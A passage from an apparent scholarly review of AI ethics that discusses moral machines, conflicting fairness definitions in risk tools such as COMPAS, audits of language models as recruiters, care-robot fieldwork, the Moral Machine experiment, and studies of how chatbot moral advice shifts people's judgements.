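Reiter and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology surveyed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 on moral machines. One, by Formosa and Ryan, openly argued for developing such machines, two argued against it, and seven were neutral. These counts are weak evidence of opinion in the field, because one reviewer chose the papers by following citations, and the ten did not include work by Poulsen and colleagues, Cave and colleagues, or Herzog.

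The survey suggests that moral machines may be better suited to aiding human judgement than to acting autonomously. This would keep a person in charge, but such an aid is almost exactly the device that Herzog warns about. Reiter and colleagues recognise a related danger, which they call normative lock-in, where developers could build today's dominant moral views into machines and so make those views harder to revise. They recommend that ethicists and engineers design for several moral perspectives, but a machine that offers several would still need a way to choose what to do.

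### What general-purpose assistants change

In 2019 Winfield called the demand to stop commercial development premature, because the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes. Companies now sell language models to the public, and people bring them moral problems every day. Suppose a woman asks an assistant which of her father's tablets she can crush into his porridge, because he keeps refusing them. The developer could train the assistant to decline, to answer only the question about crushing tablets, to ask whether her father understands what he is refusing, or to tell her that hiding medicine is wrong. Answering only the question about crushing might be accurate and medically safe, but it would help her override his refusal. None of these options avoids the moral question, so the developer has to choose one or leave the choice to whatever the model happened to learn.

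This calls for a policy, not an artificial moral agent. The developer could write a rule that sends every question about hidden medication to a doctor or pharmacist. But, as Lazar argues, rules can't cover every situation, so developers have a reason to want an assistant that can recognise for itself that the father's state of mind matters. Such an assistant could still explain what is at stake and leave the decision to the daughter, a role close to Corti's. If it controlled a dispenser and mixed the tablets into the porridge itself, it would be much closer to the machines that van Wynsberghe and Robbins oppose.

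Their advice to restrict the context is now hard to follow for these products, because companies sell them for their generality, and the porridge case shows that safety alone isn't enough. Other objections have become stronger. A fluent assistant can seem to care far more easily than the robots of 2018 could, and a mistaken principle in a widely used model affects everyone who asks it for advice. Their objection to inevitability still holds, because companies choose how much authority to give an assistant. A developer could let it draft a message to the father's doctor but require the daughter to send it. The decision would then be hers, as long as she reads the message first.

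## How researchers study the social effects of AI

Whether the daughter reads the message before she sends it is a question of fact, and nobody can answer it by examining the assistant alone. Somebody has to find out what people do with it. Social-domain AI ethics asks many questions like this, and researchers who want a full answer have to do five things:

1. Define the sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, rules and institutions through which it has its effects.
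2. Identify the people it affects.
3. Measure or observe the effects.
4. Compare the effects with a standard, such as fairness or a legal right.
5. Assign duties to people and institutions.

For the care robot that reports refused tablets, the system would include the nurses, the residents, the reporting procedure and the staffing budget. The robot affects all the residents, including those who take their tablets without complaint, because they may all see less of the nurse. Researchers could count missed doses and minutes of conversation before and after the robot arrives, and ask whether the home still respects residents' right to refuse treatment and meets their need for company. They might then recommend that the manufacturer limit the robot's waiting time, or that the home keep a nurse on the medicine round.

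As Moor's classification implies, researchers can do all of this without assuming that the robot is a moral agent. They can also study whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice without deciding what kind of thing the chatbot is. If the care robot turned out to be a moral agent, it might have duties of its own, but the residents would have missed the same doses and be just as lonely.

Stahl (2021), in *Ethical Issues of AI*, lists 39 issues drawn from ten case studies, with 42 interviews, and a survey with 41 usable responses from experts. Nearly all concern people, such as job losses and reduced human contact. The clearest exception is the "awakening" of AI, and Stahl puts metaphysical issues in a separate category. He also explains how duties are usually divided among the developer, who builds a system, the deployer, who decides how to use it, and the user, who benefits from it. A job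 applicant rejected by software doesn't fit any of these roles, so a list of duties based on them could easily leave her out.

*A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI* (Brown, Larasati and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 33 practitioners at three technology companies. The companies often put their customers before groups their systems might disadvantage, and the practitioners met confusion and resistance over whom to count as affected and what to measure. Most of the research Brown and colleagues reviewed came from rich countries. AI's social effects may differ elsewhere, and Hagerty and Rubinov have reviewed these effects globally.

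### Two groups and one risk tool

Fairness is a common standard for judging these effects, but its several mathematical definitions can conflict. Suppose a court uses a tool that labels some defendants as having a high risk of reoffending. The tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will, so the base rates are 50% and 20%.

The tool works equally well for both groups on two measures. Its precision is 70%, meaning 70% of the people it labels high risk will reoffend. Its true-positive rate is also 70%, meaning it labels 70% of the people who will reoffend as high risk. In group A, it therefore correctly labels 350 people as high risk. These are 70% of everyone it labels high risk, so the total is 500, including 150 people who will not reoffend.

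| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend, high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| Will reoffend, low-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend, high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend, low-risk label | 350 | 740 |
| False-positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who are labeled high-risk. A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get this label as one in group B.

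Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, in which *p* is the base rate:

False-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true-positive rate

For group A, this is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3, and for group B it is 0.25 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075. Only the first term differs between the groups. A more accurate tool would lower both rates, but if its precision and true-positive rate were the same for both groups, group A's rate would still be four times group B's unless both fell to zero.

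The developer could equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up something else. Lowering group A's rate to 7.5% at the same precision would require labelling so few people high-risk that the tool would identify only 17.5% of those in the group who will reoffend, instead of 70%. Raising group B's rate to 30% at the same true-positive rate would reduce its precision to 37%, so a high-risk label would be correct much less often in group B than in group A.

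In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this also holds when people set the scores.

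### The dispute over COMPAS

These results help explain an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's scores for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

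Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was similar for black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS passed.

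Both sides had their figures roughly right, but they used different definitions of fairness. The base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with equal precision for both groups could not also have had equal false-positive and false-negative rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true-positive rate for white defendants as for black ones, its false-positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for black defendants.

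The base rates are open to dispute because ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups' rates comes from policing. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well in both groups without predicting crimes equally well.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found that a data-processing error by ProPublica had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures but hardly affects the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

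### Why choosing a measure is a moral decision

The formula shows which measures conflict, but which of them matters most depends partly on what happens to people labelled high-risk. Suppose the label adds 30 days in custody. Someone who would not have reoffended then serves an average of 9 extra days in group A (30 × 0.3) and 2.25 in group B. Chouldechova uses this kind of calculation to show how unequal false-positive rates can lead to unequal punishment.

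A judge might still prefer equal precision, so that the label is equally strong evidence about every defendant. People worried about future victims might care most about the offenders the tool misses. Each could accept all the numbers in the table and still object to the others' choice, because they disagree about whose interests should count for more.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that which kind of error is worse depends on the setting and can't be determined mathematically. If software wrongly passes a job application, the employer can still reject the applicant after an interview, but an applicant it wrongly rejects may not get another chance. In a criminal court, they suggest, we might worry most about wrongly labelling someone as dangerous. In a care home that predicts which residents will fall, either error could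 be worse, depending on how staff respond. If they send a physiotherapist to high-risk residents, missing someone is probably the worse mistake, but if they stop those residents from walking alone, a false alarm could take away much of a resident's freedom.

### Audits and field experiments in hiring

In an audit, researchers give a system inputs that differ in one respect and compare the outputs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models acting as recruiters. They created pairs of fictitious applicants for 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview.

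GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers for the two applicants in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B.

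Gao and colleagues also compared men and women. The table gives both results for six models, in percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women* |
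| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names* | no significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no significant gap | no significant gap |

*Not significant after the correction.

This is strong evidence that language models differ in how they respond to names, and that an employer can't assume a new version will behave like the old one. It is weaker evidence about why the models differ. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the original bias, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. They also say that the bias depends on how people prompt the model, but they used the same prompt throughout. An employer who asked a model to rank 50 applicants might get a different result.

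Other audits have found the more familiar kind of bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which language models that screened résumés reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. That software included an internal Amazon tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The audits' results need not contradict each other, because the researchers tested different systems, but together they make it unsafe to generalise about which groups language models favour.

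A field experiment takes place in the real setting. Gao and colleagues copied their method from economists, who sent fictitious applications to actual employers. In the largest experiment Gao and colleagues describe, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. This measured the companies' decisions, whatever mix of people and software made them. An audit of a model measures only the model's answers, which a recruiter might ignore. To find out how a model affects who gets an interview, an experimenter could randomly assign applications to recruiters who see its recommendations and recruiters who don't, and compare the results.

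Neither method treats the software as a wrongdoer, and neither does the law. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a company that sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Watching people use the technology

Ethnographers spend time among the people they study, watch what they do and talk to them about it. Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech (2026) used this method in *Placing a Robot* to study a nursing home near Barcelona, which in 2023 tried out Temi, a mobile robot that can hold a conversation. Temi's tasks included giving mealtime reminders, enlivening the music session and reading out the news. The ethnographer visited about twice a week for seven weeks, for around five hours at a time. Thirty residents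 and six care workers took part.

The residents and staff had expected the robot to work on its own. Instead, it needed long adjustments before it could find its way around, talk to people or schedule reminders, and when it failed, a care worker often had to deal with it. The roboticists returned only twice to reprogram it. Staff and residents became unsure what to do with it, and it ended up mostly switched off at the back of the room.

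A laboratory test of Temi's speech recognition would not have revealed this extra work. But the seven weeks were only the start of a one-year project, so we can learn little from them about how a home might use a robot that already worked well. The home also chose residents in better health, and the ethnographer often helped them use the robot, so they might have abandoned it even sooner without her.

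Staff sometimes find ways to make unreliable technology work. For *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes*, Chang and Wang (2026) spent six months studying two homes that had installed sensors and AI software to detect falls, and interviewed 30 caregivers. The caregivers worked out where devices should go, used manual routines alongside the system when it was unstable, and turned their solutions into shared rules. Managers who checked only whether the system was in use could have missed how much work the staff did to make it usable.

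Chang and Wang conclude that such adaptation is the defining feature of effective technology in nursing homes. Their evidence shows that caregivers adapted the system, but not that this improved care, because they did not compare these homes with ones where staff used it as the manufacturer intended. They found the homes through a technology company, and both were demonstration facilities that regularly received visitors. They interviewed caregivers but not the residents whom the sensors monitored.

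The choice of interviewees can limit other fieldwork in the same way. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) draws on more than 100 hours of observation at an English organisation that used machine learning to help prevent falls among older people. Its 53 interviews were with data scientists, managers, consultants and administrators, who can explain how the programme worked but not what it was like to be an older person whose risk the software was assessing.

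Some effects appear only over time. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a year-long study of the use of an AI tool for planning radiotherapy. The study included 24 interviews, five workshops, and 52 sessions in which clinical staff thought aloud while using the tool. The phrase "rubber stamping" came up to describe approving the AI's decisions without careful checking. Hospital records might not reveal this habit, because a plan that someone has checked carefully can look the same as one they have merely approved.

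### Why the setting matters

Computer scientists usually simplify a problem through abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. Selbst and colleagues accept that this works for many purposes but warn against treating fairness as a property of software. They argue that it belongs to social and legal systems, such as a court or a hiring process, of which the software is only one part.

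Suppose a developer managed to give a risk tool a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. If judges detained everyone with a high-risk label in one group but ignored half of the labels in the other, they could wrongly detain 10% of the harmless people in one group and 5% in the other. The developer's guarantee would be true of the labels but not of the detentions. Selbst and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap, and they describe four more:

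- In the portability trap, designers reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions don't hold, such as a different court.
- In the formalism trap, they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. The law also considers reasons and procedures, so firing someone because of her race is illegal even when firing the same person for another reason would not be.
- In the ripple effect trap, they forget that a tool changes how people behave. A judge who sees a precise score may trust it more than her own judgement.
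- In the solutionism trap, they never ask whether the best solution involves technology at all.

The people who use a system can substantially change its social effects. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child welfare screening tool scores families when someone calls a hotline to report possible maltreatment. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), an independent analysis found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took a report further. The workers who made the decisions reduced this to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. An audit of the algorithm alone would therefore have overstated the disparity in the county's decisions, although a smaller disparity does not prove that the workers made better decisions.

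Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can study everything that surrounds a system, and recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge, as well as the technical ones. Testing software in isolation is still useful, and they go too far if they mean otherwise. Learning that Amazon's tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" was a good reason not to use it, whatever the recruiters would have done with its scores.

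### Attribution, measurement and standards

Even when researchers choose a system well, it can be hard to tell what caused an effect. If residents become lonelier after a care robot arrives, the robot may be the cause, but the home may also have cut its staff in the same month. Researchers could compare the home with similar homes that have no robots, or randomly choose which homes receive robots first. Such comparisons aren't possible for every effect. Stahl's list includes a negative impact on democracy, and researchers can't observe how the same country would have developed without AI.

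Researchers may also concentrate on what they can measure. Selbst and colleagues give the example of sentencing, which has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score measures only how likely someone is to reoffend, so judges who rely on it may give the other purposes less weight. In Allegheny County, the official evaluation measured the tool's accuracy and racial disparities. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* objects that these measures cannot determine whether poverty should count as a sign of risk. Even if poverty predicts maltreatment reports well, it could still be unjust to investigate families more often because they are poor.

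Brown and colleagues similarly found in their review that practitioners generally paid more attention to the quality of their tools, including bias in the data, than to wider effects on society. An earlier analysis they cite found that 85 sets of ethical guidelines mostly interpreted justice as fairness, and fairness as avoiding unwanted bias. Only six mentioned solidarity, which includes sharing the benefits of AI more widely. This may be partly because bias is easier to test for than solidarity.

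Even with better measurements, researchers would still need a moral standard. Gao and colleagues say that a preference for Black applicants is no more desirable than a preference for White ones, because a recruiter should treat people equally regardless of race. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for past discrimination might disagree. The audit measures how large the preference is in each model, but deciding whether it is wrong requires a moral argument about equal treatment.

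## How a machine's moral judgements affect society

Employers who use the same language model to screen applicants all adopt that model's preferences. Moral advice can spread in the same way. A developer selects values for a model by writing principles or by collecting people's verdicts. Training then makes the model tend to give answers that reflect these values, more or less accurately, to everyone who asks. Machine ethicists mostly study the selection and the training, while social-domain researchers study how the answers affect the people who get them.

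Suppose a model tends to advise people to hide medicine in a confused parent's food. A nurse with the same opinion would influence only the families she meets, and other nurses would advise differently. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them asked about hiding medicine, 9,000 families would get advice from the same source in a week, though the advice would vary somewhat with the wording of the question.

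Even in a small, old system, much depends on who trains it. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx, the Andersons' program for advising health workers, cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. It can only approximate the ethicist who trained it. If every hospital had installed the program, one ethicist's view of when to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment would have influenced the care of patients whose own doctors might have judged differently.

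### The Moral Machine experiment

A developer could avoid relying on one expert by asking the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes an online game, launched in 2016, about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing somebody. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

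The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, and whether the characters were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Players' strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of saving young characters was 0.49 higher than that of saving older ones. Since the car always spares one group and kills the other, players must have saved the younger group about three quarters of the time.

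Awad and colleagues compared cultures by calculating nine scores for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouping the countries with the most similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence.

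The clusters differed mainly in how strong their preferences were. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also gave humans less priority over pets, and favoured women and fit people more strongly. Some differences matched social conditions. For example, players in countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low status less equally.

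The players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. The game also showed them exactly who would die, which no real car could predict. Awad and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

### Why a survey does not settle what a car should do

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle the moral question. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed a rule against choosing victims by personal features such as age. Most players preferred to save the young, which would break this rule. The disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong.

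A benchmark in AI is a set of data together with a measure of how well a program performs on it. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) objects to using the Moral Machine data as a benchmark. A program would do well by choosing what most players chose, so he argues that the test would measure only agreement with average opinion. Talat and colleagues made a similar objection to Delphi. LaCroix adds that some members of the Moral Machine team soon proposed automating decisions by aggregating people's answers, although one of them had described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive.

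LaCroix also thinks this use misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion. Most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but would not push someone into its path for the same result. Philosophers compare the two cases to try to find out which difference explains these reactions. LaCroix concludes that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

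A utilitarian would dispute this last claim and say that saving the five is the right answer in both cases. But LaCroix's criticism doesn't depend on the claim, because most players may have got a dilemma wrong even if it has a right answer, and a benchmark can't supply a right answer if there isn't one.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts this, but objects when researchers present a measure of acceptance as a measure of ethics. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) therefore recommend talking about "values" instead of "ethics", because it is then natural to ask whose values they are.

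Before averaging the Moral Machine responses, a carmaker would have to decide whether it is fairer to give equal weight to every participant or to every country. The 130 countries in the data had between 101 and 448,125 participants each. Weighting participants equally would make the country with the most participants count over 4,000 times as much as the one with the fewest. Weighting countries equally would give each participant in the smaller group thousands of times the influence of a participant in the larger one.

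The survey is more useful for predicting how people will react. Awad and colleagues say that a government may refuse to give children priority, but should then be ready to explain its reasons when a car kills a child.

### Rare dilemmas and ordinary driving

Carmakers seem less interested in trolley problems than academics are. Martins Martinho (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared academic articles on the ethics of self-driving cars with industry reports. Both prioritised safety and cybersecurity and accepted that self-driving cars would still have accidents. But trolley problems dominated the academic discussion, while the companies only alluded to them and concentrated on traffic rules, collision-avoidance technology and reducing their legal liability. The reports were public, so they may not include everything the companies discussed in private.

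A self-driving car company makes moral choices even if its cars never face a trolley problem, because a car divides risk between people whenever it drives near them. Suppose that passing a cyclist closely saves the passengers ten seconds and adds a one-in-ten-million chance of hitting the cyclist. A driver who does this 1,000 times a year will almost certainly never hit anyone as a result, but a fleet that does it a billion times a year will hit about 100 cyclists. Whoever set the fleet's passing distance has decided how much danger cyclists should accept for the passengers' convenience.

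### The values that language models express

Researchers can test a language model's values by giving it questions that people have already answered. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested 21 models from six companies on 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour. In most, someone violates one of the five concerns in moral foundations theory or a sixth, liberty. For example, a girl disobeys her father by taking the car after her curfew. In the rest, someone only breaks a social convention, such as by refusing to replace an old telephone.

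Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers to each question. From the model's rating, he then subtracted the average rating given by a representative sample of Americans in an earlier survey. Hypothetical ratings of 1.8 from a model and 2.3 from Americans for the curfew case would give a difference of −0.5.

The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. In the theory behind the test, this pattern is typical of political liberals. The largest gap was for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Models from the same company tended to resemble each other. For almost all the companies, the larger and more capable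 models were further from the American average.

Kirgis calls these results preliminary. He used one human sample and few questions, and he could not determine which stage of training produced the differences. He suggests that the loyalty questions may often set loyalty against honesty, which developers deliberately encourage. If so, the models may not give loyalty less weight in general.

The American ratings came from a survey published in 2015, so opinion may have changed since. We also can't use them to compare the models with people in other countries. Kirgis notes that moral foundations vary considerably between cultures. The weaker preference for saving the young in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster is one sign of this. The gap between models and people may be even wider in countries where people give more weight to authority than Americans do. To find out, researchers would have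 to give the same descriptions to people in those countries and to models in their languages.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes another comparison, in which 940 people and two OpenAI models rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. The correlation could still be strong because it requires only that the ratings rise and fall together. If people rated three acts −2, 0 and 2, and a model rated them −4, 1 and 5, the ratings would correlate almost perfectly.

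LaCroix's objection applies here too, because a difference from average opinion isn't necessarily a moral mistake. Kirgis asks whether developers should aim to match a human average at all. But the comparisons show that a company that changes its model may also change the moral advice its customers get, even if it didn't intend to take sides.

### Whether people follow a machine's moral advice

These differences matter more if people act on what a model tells them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an argument for it. The researchers told some participants that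 the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The table shows how many approved of pushing the stranger.

| Advice | In favour of pushing | Against pushing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but neither the argument nor the supposed adviser had a significant effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it. Every group received advice, so we can't tell how far each recommendation moved people from their original views. The study also counted only participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the results leave out people who paid little attention.

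In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested how advice affects people's answers to everyday moral problems. In one problem, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for both options, and 189 people in Britain read one side's advice on six such problems. Half believed that a philosopher had written it. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read the altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

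In their next experiment, 490 people answered one of these problems and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. For half of them, Landes and colleagues had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project, to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. The people who got useless advice rated the chatbot very poorly, but when it then gave sensible advice on the original problem, they followed it as much as the people who had seen it perform well.

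In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice that seems good enough, instead of weighing its reasons. Another possible explanation is that someone who reads only "sell it to your uncle" remembers for themselves that a promise matters, and so changes their mind for a good reason that the chatbot never mentioned.

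Krügel and colleagues warn that chatbots give developers considerable power over users' moral judgements. A developer could train a model not to give moral advice, but Krügel and colleagues point out that the model might not recognise a moral question. This could happen in the laptop example, as in the example of the tablets crushed into porridge, if the seller asked only which price to accept.

### How long the influence lasts

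Teng and colleagues tested whether such changes last. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for a lower rating if the participant's first rating was above 5, and for a higher one if it was below 5. Forty-seven participants gave new ratings about two weeks later.

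| Conversation | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted, but the differences between the last two columns were not statistically significant, so Teng and colleagues go too far when they say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Their experiment also included no human persuader, so it did not test their suggestion that influence from a chatbot may last longer than influence from other people.

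Part of the change could have happened without persuasion. Someone who gives an unusually high or low rating will often give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The stable average after the neutral conversations doesn't exclude this, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but a larger experiment in which the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for a higher or lower rating would be more convincing.

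Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person. The chatbot also had instructions to persuade, and a general assistant without them might have a smaller effect, or affect only people who ask for its opinion.

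### How people rate a machine against an ethicist

People often say they would rather take moral advice from a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether people still say this after reading a machine's advice. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked GPT-4 to answer them in his style.

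In a pilot study, ordinary people, business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy compared the two answers without knowing who had written them. They judged GPT-4's answer more useful 57% of the time. Only the ordinary participants clearly preferred it, choosing it 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them for this to be significant.

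In the main experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. After reading both answers, 53.2% of those who saw the authors' names preferred the human's answer, as did 46.3% of those who did not see the names. Reading the advice probably made people less reluctant to use a machine, but the wording of the question may also have contributed, because participants were first asked whom they would want to advise them and later which answer was more useful.

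GPT-4o did even better in an earlier comparison with Appiah's column. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators rated its advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the evaluators saw no significant difference in nuance.

High ratings don't prove that the advice is right. Style can influence ratings, which is how *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* explains the results of an experiment in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates. Meincke and colleagues reduced this influence by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah's writing. Readers may also rate advice highly because they agree with it. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 on average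 and selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both.

### Whether moral views are converging

If millions of people take advice from a few models, their moral views might become more alike. Teng and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiment doesn't test it. A machine can influence many people without making their views more alike.

A model makes people's views more alike only if it gives them similar advice. The early ChatGPT sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it, depending on how people worded the question. Suppose half of its users got each answer, with an argument, and reacted like the participants in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues. About 48.5% would approve of pushing the stranger, and two users chosen at random would agree about half the time. If all of them got the advice against pushing, 27%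 would approve, and two users would agree about 61% of the time.

People also use different models. Kirgis found that most models differed from the American average in the same direction, but that each company's models also had their own pattern. Some models may adapt their advice to what a user already thinks, which could preserve or even strengthen disagreements. A person who changes their mind about one manager's favouritism may not judge other cases differently.

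Researchers could test whether AI assistants make people's moral views more alike by measuring how much those views vary in a large group, giving a random half of the group an assistant for a year, and then measuring again. If views became more alike only in that half, the assistant would probably be the cause. A survey of the whole population would be harder to interpret, because people who use the same assistants may also follow the same news and talk to each other.

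## Why reviews separate machine ethics from social effects

To find out whether AI assistants make people's moral views more alike, researchers need to know both how developers select a model's values and how users respond to its advice. Many reviews of AI ethics cover only one of these subjects. Some leave out machine ethics, with or without explaining why, and others neglect the social effects. Readers can check a stated reason, but without one they can't tell whether the reviewer rejected the topic, ran out of time or never thought of it.

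### Müller's three versions

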